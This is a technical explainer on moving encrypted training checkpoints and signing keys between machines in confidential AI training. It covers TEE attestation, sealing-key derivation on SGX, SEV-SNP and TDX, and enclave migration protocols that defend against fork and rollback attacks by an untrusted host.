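# Moving sealed checkpoints and signing keys between machines in confidential AI training

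## What a restart breaks in a confidential training run

Confidential computing lets someone run software on another party's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the data or change it unnoticed. It relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature of recent server processors that shields part of a machine's memory from the operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A company that trains an AI model in a rented data centre can use TEEs to keep its data and half-trained model from the people who run the data centre, and to show an auditor or other outsider which program did the training.

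Both uses become harder when training stops on one machine and resumes on another, which happens often in long runs. The protected memory is lost with the old machine, leaving only an encrypted copy of the training state on disk and any signed records the software has produced so far. The new machine has to decrypt the copy, and anyone who checks the records has to be able to tell that they come from one run.

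### What a TEE protects, and from whom

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives a common industry definition of a TEE: unauthorized parties cannot view or tamper with data in use inside it, or tamper with its code. These parties can include the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the building's hardware. Here, "the host" means all of them.

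Some TEEs, called enclaves, protect part of one application. Intel SGX is the best-known example. Others, called confidential VMs, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both work this way. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, compares the two in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). Enclaves leave less code to trust and review, but developers have to split their applications to fit them. Enclaves also handle heavy memory use poorly and do not support GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Confidential VMs run existing software unchanged, but they contain much more code that has to be trusted and reviewed.

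Sources disagree on how much of a large training run can fit inside TEEs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditable fine-tuning, calls it impractical to train modern large models inside a TEE, so its design runs the training outside and verifies it afterwards from ordinary processor TEEs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for privacy-preserving training in which a processor TEE holds the model and the optimizer state, while an untrusted GPU computes the gradients and the TEE spot-checks them. Newer hardware weakens the objection to training inside a TEE. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protected boundary on these GPUs extends from the confidential VM over the link to the GPU and across the connections between GPUs, although the data the paper lists (prompts, generated tokens) come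 from running a finished model, not training one. The restart problem arises wherever a TEE holds state that the run must not lose.

### How evidence binds a key to code

The platform computes a measurement so that a remote party can check what is running inside a TEE. The measurement is a hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE, so changing either one changes the hash. SGX and SEV-SNP put a single measurement into their evidence. TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change while the virtual machine runs, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the same hash.

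A measurement does not cover memory pages added after startup, as ANSSI points out. The usual remedy is a boot chain, in which each piece of software checks the next one before starting it. But in the cloud offerings that ANSSI looked at, the chain usually ends at the operating system's kernel and does not include the application. A training script is measured only if the chain reaches it.

Attestation is the procedure by which the platform signs the measurement and somebody else checks the result. In the vocabulary of the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for remote attestation, an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party decides on that basis whether to trust the Attester. The same evidence can carry a small piece of data that the software inside the TEE supplies, and this is how a public key comes to be attached to measured code:

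1. The software in the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It hashes the public key and requests evidence containing that hash, often together with a random challenge from the verifier, so that old evidence will not pass for new.
3. The platform signs the measurement, the hash and its own TCB version. TCB stands for trusted computing base, and the TCB version is the set of security version numbers of the firmware and microcode on which the TEE relies.
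4. The verifier traces the signature to the processor vendor's certificate, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and checks that the public key it received matches the hash.

On Intel machines, a special enclave called the quoting enclave signs a local report about a TDX virtual machine, turning it into a quote that a remote party can check. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel, describes this process.

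Without the key in the evidence, a verifier would learn only that a suitable TEE exists somewhere. The evidence describes an environment, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that something further must connect that environment to the remote endpoint. Even with the key included, the signature proves only that the measured code submitted this hash. A program that published its private key would obtain the same evidence, so the claim that the private key stays inside the TEE depends on someone having read the measured code.

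### Why long runs restart, and from what

Training a large model spreads one computation across many machines, so a fault in one can halt the rest. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, where the entire job had to restart whenever a single GPU failed. Four spare servers were kept alongside the sixty in use. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster. It also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs.

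Training runs restart for deliberate changes as well as hardware failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that 9,582 of the incidents on the company's platform over three months, about 17%, were deliberate restarts to adjust code or data. One job on a 1,000-GPU cluster went through 28 runs in ten days. Deliberate restarts complicate attestation because changed code has a different measurement, so an honest training run may well have several measurements.

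After a restart, the replacement machines load the latest checkpoint. The software saves these periodically, about every 2.2 hours during the main phase of the training that Lablup observed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists a checkpoint's contents as the weights at full precision, the optimizer's state, counters for steps and tokens, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration. The optimizer's state makes up most of the checkpoint. Adam, the usual type of optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training cannot restart successfully without them, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Storing the weight and both averages as four-byte numbers takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for a model of 1.2 trillion parameters.

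If a restart restores the wrong data position, the model trains on some documents twice or not at all. If it restores the wrong random state, the resumed run diverges from what the uninterrupted run would have done, and nobody can later check it by exact recomputation.

In ordinary training, restarting a run doesn't depend on particular hardware. Any machine that can read the storage can resume the run, and the checkpoint format of Tao and colleagues even allows a different arrangement of GPUs. When the checkpoint is encrypted under a key kept in a TEE, access to the storage is no longer enough.

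### Machines A, B and C

A hypothetical training run lasts 25,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Two restarts divide it into three uninterrupted stretches of training, called segments. Each letter stands for one machine, though in practice it would be a group of servers, and a restart might replace only a few of them.

| Machine | Steps | How the segment ends | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
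| A | 1 to 10,000 | The operator preempts A (takes it back for other use), with notice | Step 10,000 |
| B | 10,001 to 17,400 | B fails without notice | Step 17,000 |
| C | 17,001 to 25,000 | The run is complete | Step 25,000 |

Before it stops, A has time to save its state and, if the protocol provides for it, communicate with B. B has no chance to do either before it fails, so whatever C needs from B must already be in storage or with a third party. C also repeats the 400 steps that B had completed and lost. If the software signs a record of every step, each step from 17,001 to 17,400 now has two valid records, even though nobody has cheated.

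### Three keys and two goals

Three different keys are at work in this example, and it is easy to mix them up.

The hardware attestation key belongs to the platform and signs attestation evidence for the TEEs on that machine. It never moves with the workload, so when machine B replaces machine A, a different key signs B's evidence. A verifier can still check both signatures through the vendor's certificates, but nothing in them connects B to A.

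The checkpoint key is the symmetric key that encrypts the saved training state, and it must reach the successor. The simplest way to store secrets in a TEE is to tie them to one machine. In SGX, the processor derives a sealing key from its own secret, and data that an enclave encrypts under that key can be decrypted only on the same machine. An enclave that moves to another machine therefore loses access to everything it sealed, as Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*. If A seals its checkpoint key this way and does nothing else, B receives terabytes of ciphertext it cannot decrypt. Alternatively, a trusted third party can give the new machine the key after checking its attestation evidence. ANSSI expects this to be the more common method in clouds because workloads there move between machines.

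The training software uses the run signing key to sign its records, such as a statement that the weights had a certain hash after step 10,000. It puts the public half of the key into the attestation evidence. Unlike with the other two keys, the designer can choose whether to transfer this one from A to B. If B receives A's run signing key along with the checkpoint, one public key verifies the records of every segment, but every machine that has ever held the private key can sign in the run's name. If B instead generates a new key and has it attested, a thief who takes B's key cannot sign as A, but an outsider sees two unrelated public keys and needs some other reason to connect them.

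People probably confuse these three keys because all of them can appear in a single exchange. Machine B sends evidence signed with its hardware attestation key and receives the checkpoint key in return. The decrypted checkpoint may then contain machine A's run signing key.

The choice about the run signing key arises because a restart has two separate goals. The first is to reopen the state so that B can decrypt A's checkpoint but the host cannot. The second is to prove to outsiders that the segments belong to the same run. A run can reopen its state perfectly at every restart and still leave an auditor with three sets of records, under three public keys, and no proof that they came from the same run. The goals also guard against different parties. Secrecy protects the developer's model, but the developer is one of the parties who might lie to an auditor, so a checkpoint key that the developer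 holds gives the auditor no assurance.

### What the host can do

In the threat model for restarts, the host stores the checkpoints, carries every message between machines, and decides what runs where and when. Alder and colleagues assume an adversary with physical access, full control of the operating system and hypervisor, and the ability to read and alter all network traffic. They also assume that the adversary cannot break sound cryptography or, in general, the TEE on any single machine.

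That last assumption is optimistic. ANSSI notes that processor vendors do not promise to stop physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes simple physical attacks in its scope, such as listening in on a memory bus, but excludes long, invasive ones. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. A restart protocol cannot repair a TEE that fails in this way, and can at most carry over to B and C whatever protection A actually had.

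TEEs do not guarantee availability, because the host can refuse the resources that the protected software needs. Swidowski and colleagues give this reason for TDX, and it holds for every TEE. The host can stop the run at any step or delete every checkpoint, and no protocol between TEEs can prevent it.

A realistic goal for a protocol is to prevent, or at least expose, a resumption that looks proper but is not. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats rollback as a grey area that some vendors protect against and others do not, so a designer cannot assume protection.

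Rollback means restarting a TEE from authentic state that is no longer the latest. For example, C requests the latest checkpoint, and the host supplies the one from step 12,000, which B really did save and which decrypts without error. Authenticated encryption detects changes to a checkpoint but not the existence of a newer one, so designs add a counter or an outside service to track which checkpoint is the latest. A host, or a developer working with it, could use rollback to redo an inconvenient stretch of training and present only the second attempt. C's ordinary resumption from step 17,000 loses 400 steps but is not a rollback, because no later saved state exists. A rule against every return to an older checkpoint would also block the manual restarts that Wan and colleagues describe, in which engineers repeat several steps to confirm that new code gives bit-for-bit the same loss curve.

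A fork is two live copies of a run continuing from the same saved state. The host starts machine C from the checkpoint of step 17,000 and starts another machine, D, from the same file. Both run genuine measured code on genuine hardware, so both qualify for the checkpoint key unless somebody counts the copies. If the run signing key travels with the checkpoint, both sign with it. The developer could then show an auditor the records from C and release the model from D.

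The host does not need a fourth machine. It can leave A running after the handover to B, or it can cut B's network connection, declare B dead, and start C while B continues past step 17,400. Neither C nor the auditor can distinguish a crashed machine from a disconnected one. In the honest version of the example, B's records end at step 17,400 because B stopped running, but an auditor who receives those records only through the host cannot verify that they ended there.

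## Sealing keys and what they are bound to

Sealing encrypts data inside a TEE, for storage outside it, under a key that the TEE can derive again later from a hardware or platform secret, so nobody has to store the key. The TEE requests the key once to encrypt the data and again to decrypt it, and gets the same key only if every input to the derivation is the same. The inputs can therefore restrict decryption to a particular chip, by including a secret inside that chip, or to an unchanged program, by including a hash of the program.

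### SGX: the chip, plus the program or its signer

An SGX enclave obtains its sealing key through a processor instruction called EGETKEY. Anati, Gueron and colleagues, in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, give Intel's account of it. In simplified form, the derivation is:

sealing key = KDF(chip secret, owner value, identity, version numbers, key ID)

KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns a secret and some further inputs into a key. Changing any input gives an unrelated key.

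The enclave chooses the identity from two values that the processor recorded when it loaded the enclave. MRENCLAVE is the enclave's measurement, a hash over the contents, position and security flags of every memory page, so a key based on it is available only to exactly the same program. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer, so a key based on it is also available to other versions of a product from the same signer.

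An enclave can request the key for its own security version or an earlier one, but not a later one. A repaired enclave can therefore open data sealed by the faulty version it replaced, but the faulty version cannot open anything sealed under the new version. The same rule applies to the processor's firmware version. *SRX* (Andrade, Silva and Correia), a system for sharing sealed data between machines, stores both version numbers unencrypted beside the data so that the enclave can request the right old key after an update.

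The machine's owner can change every sealing key on the machine at once by changing the owner value, for example before handing the machine to somebody else. Restoring the old value restores access to data sealed under the old keys. This gives the operator of a rented data centre one more way to stop a run, but doesn't let them read its data.

The choice of identity matters in training because developers restart runs to change the code. With MRENCLAVE, the changed program cannot unseal data sealed before the change. MRSIGNER lets it do so, but also lets any other program the developer signs unseal the data, including one that publishes them. This is harmless if the only secret is the developer's own model, but if the sealed data include the run signing key, the developer can extract it and sign records of training that never took place. An auditor would have to read the enclave's code to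 find out which identity it uses.

### SEV-SNP: three possible roots

A confidential VM on an AMD processor requests sealing keys from the firmware of the chip's security processor, over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) offers three root secrets from which the firmware can derive the key:

- The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from secrets unique to the chip and from the TCB version. It is also the usual hardware attestation key on these machines.
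- The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from a seed that AMD keeps for a particular cloud provider, and from the TCB version.
- The VM Root Key (VMRK) comes from a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that manages the guest's moves between machines.

The guest receives only the derived key, never the VCEK or VLEK. The firmware always mixes in a privilege level that the guest selects, a data field that the hypervisor set at launch and, if the guest's owner signed the launch details, the key the owner used. The guest can add its measurement, security version and policy, the TCB version, and two identifiers from the signed launch details.

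This flexibility allows a mistake that SGX rules out. If the guest omits its measurement and its owner did not sign the launch details, nothing in the list ties the key to the guest's software. The host could then start a different virtual machine on the same chip, with the same launch data, and request the same key. Either mixing in the measurement or having the owner sign the launch details prevents this. Even then, a training script outside the measured boot chain can change without changing the key.

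An operator can also change the guest's sealing key by accident, by putting a new job number in the hypervisor's launch data field at every restart.

Firmware updates are less of a problem because the guest can request the key for an older TCB version, as an SGX enclave can. AMD also lets the hypervisor try out new firmware and go back to the old version. During the trial, the firmware derives keys only for versions up to the last committed one, so data sealed during the trial can still be unsealed after going back.

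### Whether VLEK-based keys survive a move

A VCEK-based key cannot move with the guest to another chip. A VLEK-based key probably can, because the VLEK does not depend on the chip's identity. To obtain a VLEK, the cloud provider sends AMD's key service a TCB version and the identity of a chip. The service computes the key material from the provider's seed and the TCB version, then encrypts it under a transport key specific to that chip. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat likewise describe the VLEK as specific to a provider and the VCEK as specific to a machine (*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, 2024).

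Judging from the derivation, two machines run by the same provider should derive the same sealing key if they request the same TCB version and all the other inputs match, but AMD does not guarantee this in its description of the VLEK. AMD also refers to each provider's "seeds" in the plural, so a provider might use different seeds for different groups of machines. A developer should test the move before relying on it for a long run.

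The guest should also request the VLEK explicitly. Otherwise, the firmware uses the VLEK where the provider has loaded one and the VCEK elsewhere, so the guest might accidentally seal its data to a single chip. However, because the VLEK is shared across machines and the other inputs are not secret, an attacker who extracted it from one machine could compute the sealing keys of guests on many others.

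### TDX: borrowing a key

*Loose SEAL*, a proposal on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, says that TDX has no counterpart to the SGX sealing key, and guesses that this is because sealing keys can expose a system to rollback. The claim comes from developers who build on TDX, not from Intel. Intel (2026) revised the specification for the TDX module, the software that manages TDX virtual machines, in May 2026, so a designer should check whether the module on their machines offers a native sealing key.

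One substitute is a key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys for the rest of the machine. A virtual TPM does this in software, and its keys can outlive the machine if the operator copies the virtual TPM's state elsewhere. But if the host runs the virtual TPM outside any TEE, the host can read those keys. *Loose SEAL* also mentions recovering state from replicas on other machines, but itself proposes running an SGX enclave beside the TDX guest to supply sealing keys.

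Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* describes such an arrangement:

1. The guest obtains a TDX report containing the hash of its public key, and the host passes the report to an SGX enclave on the same machine.
2. The enclave checks the report's authentication code. Only the processor that produced the report can verify this code, so a successful check shows that the guest and the enclave share a processor.
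3. The enclave requests its own MRENCLAVE-based sealing key, derives a persistent key for the guest from it, and returns that key in encrypted form.
4. Intel's quoting enclave signs a report about the helper enclave, which lets the guest check where the key came from.

The host carries all of these messages but cannot decrypt or forge the key. Much like an SGX enclave, the guest then has a key that it can recover after a reboot, but only on the same chip.

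### What survives a restart

The table shows when a TEE can still open its sealed data. In each column, any input not mentioned stays the same.

| Source of the sealing key | Reboot on the same machine | Code update | Firmware update | Move to another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, MRENCLAVE | Yes | No | Yes, by requesting the key for the old version | No |
| SGX, MRSIGNER | Yes | Yes, with the same signer and product and no lower security version | Yes, by requesting the key for the old version | No |
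| SEV-SNP, VCEK | Yes | Only if the guest left its measurement out | Yes, by requesting the key for the old TCB version | No |
| SEV-SNP, VLEK | Yes | As for VCEK | As for VCEK | Probably, within one provider |
| SEV-SNP, VMRK | Only if the migration agent supplies the same secret again | As for VCEK, and the agent must supply the same secret | As for VCEK | Yes, if the migration agent moves the guest |
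| TDX, helper enclave | Yes | Depends on what the helper mixes in; no if the helper itself changes | Yes, if the helper requests the key for the old version | No |

Machine C in the example falls under the last column. Suppose B sealed its last checkpoint, from step 17,000, under a VCEK-based key. C starts the same software with the same firmware version and requests a key with the same options, but it gets a different key because its chip holds a different secret. Decryption fails with the same error that a damaged file would produce. This happens even if C's attestation evidence is valid, because no verifier checks that evidence during key derivation.

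The VMRK would not automatically help C either. It moves with a guest during migration, but B crashed and C is a new launch, so the migration agent would have to supply the old secret again.

### Wrapping the checkpoint key

Even when B and C can cooperate, sealing the whole checkpoint directly is a poor design. To hand a 14-terabyte checkpoint to a machine with a different sealing key, B would have to decrypt and re-encrypt all of it, which takes more than twenty minutes at ten gigabytes a second. A machine facing preemption may not have that long, and a crashed machine cannot re-encrypt the checkpoint.

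Direct sealing is also fragile when B is a group of servers. If sixty servers each seal their part of the checkpoint to their own chip, losing one server makes its part unreadable, and the run cannot resume without that part.

Key wrapping avoids re-encrypting the checkpoint. The training software generates a random checkpoint key K and encrypts the checkpoint under K. It then encrypts K itself under a sealing key and stores this small wrapped key next to the checkpoint. If S_B and S_C are the sealing keys of machines B and C, storage holds:

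- Encrypt(K, checkpoint), about 14 terabytes
- Encrypt(S_B, K), a few dozen bytes
- Encrypt(S_C, K), a few dozen bytes

Adding a machine requires one more wrapped copy of K but no change to the checkpoint. Each copy can also have its own policy. For example, one copy could be bound to the exact program for everyday restarts, and another to the program's signer for planned code updates.

However, only someone who already has K can create the copy for C, and C cannot reveal S_C to them. In practice, either C publishes a public key whose private half only C can derive, or a third party keeps K and releases it to C after checking C's evidence. Recovering from an unplanned failure requires one of these arrangements to be in place before B stops. Wrapping also cannot remove K from a machine that has had it, so the software has to encrypt later checkpoints under a new key to exclude that machine.

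### SRX: sealed data for a group of machines

SRX implements the public-key approach for SGX. Andrade and colleagues designed it for one person with a few computers who wants to recover a password file or a bitcoin wallet after losing one of the computers. It has three layers of keys. Each machine has its own key pair, the group shares a base key, and the base key protects a small group file containing the secret from which enclaves derive the keys for their data.

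A machine joins in two steps:

1. The new machine uses EGETKEY to derive a private key that it can derive again after a restart. It has Intel's attestation service certify the hash of the matching public key, together with the nonce (a random value) used in the derivation.
2. An existing member checks the certificate and asks the user for approval on a trusted display. It then wraps the base key for the newcomer and adds this copy to the group file.

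A machine opens its data later by combining its private key with the group's public key in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both sides the same secret. That secret unwraps the machine's copy of the base key, which opens the group file. No other member has to be online. A new machine can join without having seen the data, and it can open them after the machine that sealed them is gone. When a member removes a machine, the group gets a new secret for future data, but the removed machine can still open old data if it kept a copy of the earlier group file.

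On a desktop with an Intel i5-7600 processor, SRX added less than 30 milliseconds to enclave setup time, and retrieving a shared key took less than one millisecond. These measurements exclude Intel's attestation service and the time a person takes to approve a request. The time to obtain a key does not depend on the amount of data, so it would be just as short for a 14-terabyte checkpoint. The group file grows by hundreds of bytes per machine.

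The design would suit training clusters with spare servers, such as the one in the LLM360 run, which had 60 servers and four spares. The developer could enrol all 64 before training starts, and any spare could then open the latest checkpoint. Having a person approve each new machine, possibly in the middle of the night, would suit a cluster less well. SRX also doesn't control how many members continue from the same data. The migration protocol by Alder and colleagues moves a sealing key from one machine to the next and disables it at the source. They regard simultaneous access on both machines as a fork, but SRX provides that access on purpose. If two members change separate copies of the group file at the same time, the group splits, and each half seals its future data under keys the other does not have.

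In *I Can't Escape Myself*, Andrade, Silva and Correia avoid enrolment with their second design, which relies on a machine that the cloud provider promises never to replace. The application's enclave encrypts its data under a random key and, after mutual attestation, sends that key to an identical enclave on the fixed machine. The second enclave seals the key to its own chip and returns the sealed key for storage with the data. A later instance of the application on any processor can have the fixed machine unseal the key. Obtaining the key takes less than four seconds of processor time, excluding the network and Intel's service. The provider does not have to be trusted with the key, but if the fixed machine breaks, every key sealed there is lost.

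### Why an old checkpoint still looks valid

All of these designs use authenticated encryption, which detects changes to sealed data but not rollback to an older version. The tag that C checks depends only on the key, the ciphertext and any labels that B authenticated with it, so the tag on B's checkpoint from step 12,000 is still valid after B saves step 17,000.

Authenticating the step number helps only a little. If the host supplies the old file, C can verify that it comes from step 12,000, but not that five later checkpoints exist. Using a fresh key for every checkpoint does not help, because the host also stores the wrapped keys and can supply the old key with the old file. Sealing allows this replay by design, since the TEE has to be able to derive the same sealing key again.

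SRX deliberately leaves this gap open because its users may want to return to an old backup after deleting something by mistake. It shows them a timestamp as a reminder, but the timestamp normally comes from the untrusted computer. Anati and colleagues suggest combining sealing with a monotonic counter, which can only go up, so the enclave can compare the number in a file with the current count. That works for restarts on one machine, but machine C can't access a counter inside machine B, just as it can't access B's sealing key.

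## Migrating an enclave with its sealed data and counters

Sealed data and monotonic counters tie an SGX enclave to one machine. To move it to another, migration protocols transfer what the destination needs before the source machine stops. Researchers first developed ways to move an enclave's memory, then its sealed data and counters, and later very large enclaves and enclaves that stop at an arbitrary moment.

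An enclave that cannot use a GPU will rarely do the training itself, and could more plausibly be a small program that runs beside the training job, holds the checkpoint key and the run signing key, and counts the checkpoints. Moving such an enclave from machine A to machine B transfers very little data, but the host must not end up with two working copies or an outdated one.

### Moving the memory

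Cloud operators move ordinary virtual machines by copying their memory to another server and resuming them there. The hypervisor cannot do this with an enclave, because the processor encrypts the enclave's pages under a key that never leaves the chip.

Park and colleagues proposed a hardware solution in 2016, which Alder and colleagues summarise. A new instruction would let two processors agree on a migration key, and the source would send the enclave's memory encrypted under that key. The enclave's code would not have to change, but the proposal needs new processors. The group's later implementation ran only on an emulator, as Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022) report in *CTR*.

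*Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud* (Gu, Hua and colleagues, 2017) showed how to move an enclave's memory in software. The paper's library adds a control thread to each enclave. Because this thread runs inside the enclave, it can read the memory, encrypt it and write it out for the host to send to the other machine.

The copy is only useful if nothing changes while the control thread makes it. The thread cannot stop the enclave's other threads by itself, and the operating system may report them as stopped when they are still running. In Gu and colleagues' example of a bank transfer, the control thread copies the payer's balance from before the payment and the payee's balance from after it, so the copy counts the transferred money twice. In training, a copy could similarly combine the weights from after a step with the optimizer's averages from before it.

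Two-phase checkpointing prevents this. In the first phase, the control thread sets a flag in the enclave's memory, and every worker thread that reads the flag enters a loop that changes no memory. The control thread begins the second phase, copying, only when every worker is in the loop or outside the enclave. It checks this inside the enclave, so it doesn't have to rely on the operating system.

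The source enclave must also stay stopped after the move, or the host could create a fork. In one of Gu's examples, a user removes a recipient from a draft email on the source, and the host then has the destination, which still has the old list, send the email. The protocol avoids this by making the source disable itself:

1. The destination starts a fresh enclave from the same program. The source checks its attestation evidence and opens an encrypted channel to it, and accepts no other channel for this migration.
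2. The source sends its memory, encrypted under a random migration key.
3. When all the other data has arrived, the source sends the migration key.
4. The source leaves its worker threads in their loop forever.

If something goes wrong before step 3, the source deletes the migration key, which makes the encrypted copy useless, and continues running. After step 3, the source will not resume.

Gu and colleagues tested the system on two laptops and averaged 50 runs. Migrating a virtual machine with 64 enclaves took 4.7% longer than migrating one without enclaves, and added only 3 milliseconds of downtime. The enclaves were small, though, and each wrote out about 20 kilobytes in the test of checkpointing speed.

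### Two attacks on counters left behind

Alder and colleagues noticed that the earlier protocols moved an enclave's memory but not its sealed data or counters, and showed how a host could exploit the omission.

The attacks target the counter check that detects old data on a single machine. SGX can provide each enclave with up to 256 counters. The enclave increments a counter at every save and seals the new value with the data as a version number. After a restart, it accepts only data whose version number equals the counter's current value.

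In the fork attack, the host ends up with two running copies:

1. The host makes the enclave on A save its state and restart. The enclave creates a counter, increments it to 1, and seals its state as version 1.
2. The host migrates the running enclave to B, where it continues working and uses a new counter on B.
3. The host closes the application on A and restarts it with the version 1 file. A's counter still reads 1, so the enclave accepts the file.

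In the rollback attack, there is only one copy of the enclave, but it continues from old state. The attack works only if the enclave can decrypt its stored data on both machines, for example because it gets its encryption key from a cloud key service.

1. The enclave on A saves version 1, as before, then continues on A and saves versions 2, 3 and 4.
2. The host migrates the enclave to B and tells it to shut down.
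3. The enclave has no counter on B yet, so it creates one and increments it to 1 as it saves its state.
4. The host restarts the enclave on B but supplies the version 1 file from A. B's counter also reads 1, so the enclave accepts it.

Alder and colleagues describe the attacks against two published systems, a payment channel and a protocol for keeping replicated servers consistent. Both were secure on fixed machines, but a migration mechanism that ignored their counters would have made them insecure. A training run that numbered its checkpoints with such a counter would have the same weakness, because its oldest checkpoint would pass the counter check as the newest after migration.

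Gu's self-disabling source does not fully solve the problem. The flag that keeps the worker threads in their loop is in memory, and Alder and colleagues point out that Gu's paper leaves open whether the enclave also stores it persistently. If the flag is only in memory, restarting the application clears it and the fork attack succeeds. If the enclave also stores it, the enclave can never return to A, because it can't distinguish a legitimate return from a fork. That would be a serious limitation in a data centre that constantly moves work between machines.

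### Alder's protocol

Alder and colleagues set four requirements for a migration mechanism:

- A migratable enclave keeps every guarantee that SGX gives an enclave that cannot migrate.
- The enclave can move only with the machine owner's authorisation, and only to the correct destination.
- Migration makes no fork possible that the host could not already have carried out against the same enclave without migration.
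- The same applies to rollback.

The last two requirements are relative to a non-migratable version of the same enclave, so an enclave that never checks a counter remains vulnerable under the protocol.

Migration uses two pieces of software. The Migration Library is part of each enclave that needs to move, and replaces the standard functions for sealing and counters. One Migration Enclave runs on each physical machine, in a management virtual machine that never moves. When the provider sets up a machine, it gives the Migration Enclave a key or certificate so that Migration Enclaves can check that they belong to the same data centre.

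A migration from A to B works like this:

1. The application tells the library that it is about to move, and to which machine.
2. The library stops the enclave's other operations and deletes its counters on A.
3. The library checks that it is talking to a genuine Migration Enclave on A, and sends it the enclave's sealing key and counter values.
4. The Migration Enclaves on A and B check each other's attestation evidence and certificates, and A's sends the data to B's.
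5. B's Migration Enclave gives the data only to an enclave with the same measurement as the one on A.
6. The library on B confirms that it has received the data, and A's Migration Enclave deletes its copy.

The sealing key in step 3, called the Migration Sealing Key, is a random 128-bit key that the library generates once and uses for everything the enclave seals. The library wraps this key under the processor's own sealing key, and after the move, the library on B wraps it again for B's processor. The Migration Enclaves exchange about 1.3 kilobytes of data, including 256 counter values and a list of which ones are in use, regardless of the size of the checkpoint.

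Counters need a trick because an enclave cannot create one that starts at 10. It could create a new counter and increment it ten times, but platforms usually limit how often an enclave can do that. The library instead stores an offset and adds it to the hardware counter:

effective value = offset + hardware counter

Suppose the enclave in the example increments its counter once for every checkpoint, so the effective value is the number of checkpoints so far.

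| Moment | Offset | Hardware counter | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has saved step 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B has received the state | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B has saved step 17,000 | 10 | 7 | 17 |

If the host now gives B the checkpoint from step 12,000, B rejects it because the checkpoint's version number is 12 and the effective value is 17.

Deleting the counters on A prevents the fork attack. The host still has A's old files and can start the enclave there again, but those files refer to counters that no longer exist, and SGX never lets an enclave recreate a counter with the same identifier. The library waits for confirmation of the deletion before it sends anything. Unlike a permanent flag, deletion also lets the enclave return to A later, where it creates new counters.

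However, deletion does not remove the Migration Sealing Key from A. The library marks its current file on A as migrated and will not use it, but the host can supply an older file without the mark. The library would then load the key, and the enclave would detect the problem only when it tried to read a counter. Before that, the enclave could unseal its run signing key and sign on A even after the move, so the training software has to check the counter before it signs anything.

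Deleting the counters on A before delivering their values to B avoids duplicating the run, but risks losing it. Between the two steps, neither machine has usable counters, and the Migration Enclave on A holds the values. If the connection fails, the Migration Enclave keeps the values and can retry or choose another destination. If all of machine A fails, the values are lost unless the Migration Enclave had saved them somewhere.

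The protocol also requires trust in the Migration Enclaves, since each one sees the Migration Sealing Key unencrypted. Alder and colleagues let data centre operators deploy customised versions with their own policies. An auditor would have to know which versions the library accepts, because a version that leaked keys would undermine the protocol's other protections.

### What Alder and colleagues measured

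To measure the library's overhead, Alder and colleagues started an enclave, initialised the library, restarted the enclave and timed each operation. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the times with those of the standard SGX functions.

Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer on average, the largest slowdown of any counter operation. The difference for reading a counter was not statistically significant. Sealing was slightly faster than usual because the library already has its key in memory and doesn't need to request one from the processor. These differences would be negligible for a training run that increments its counter once every couple of hours.

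In a test of 1,000 enclave migrations, each migration added an average of 0.47 seconds for local attestation, communication with the Migration Enclave and sending the sealed data. This excludes the time to move the virtual machine containing the enclave, which usually takes seconds.

The Migration Enclave has 217 lines of code and the library has 940, not counting Intel's SGX libraries. A reviewer could read both in a reasonable time, which matters because both have access to secrets.

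### Whether the counters still exist

Alder's protocol depends on counters that Intel's Platform Software provides with the help of other hardware and firmware on the machine, such as the Intel Management Engine. The processor itself does not provide these counters, so a server can support enclaves without supporting them.

Recent papers describe the availability of hardware counters differently. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter et al., 2025) cites SGX as an example of a TEE that has them, while *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos et al., 2026) states that commercial TEEs rarely offer them. It is unclear whether current server hardware still supports the functions that Alder's library calls. An operator should try to create, increment and delete a counter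 on the actual machines before building on this design.

Without the counters, the protocol can still move the Migration Sealing Key safely from A to B. But it can't detect old checkpoints, and only the mark in A's file would stop the enclave from restarting on A. The mark offers little protection because the host can replace that file with an older one. Enclaves on several machines could jointly keep the counters instead. Alder and colleagues note that the enclave would then have no counters to migrate, only the keys that identify it to the group.

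### Leaving the key with somebody else

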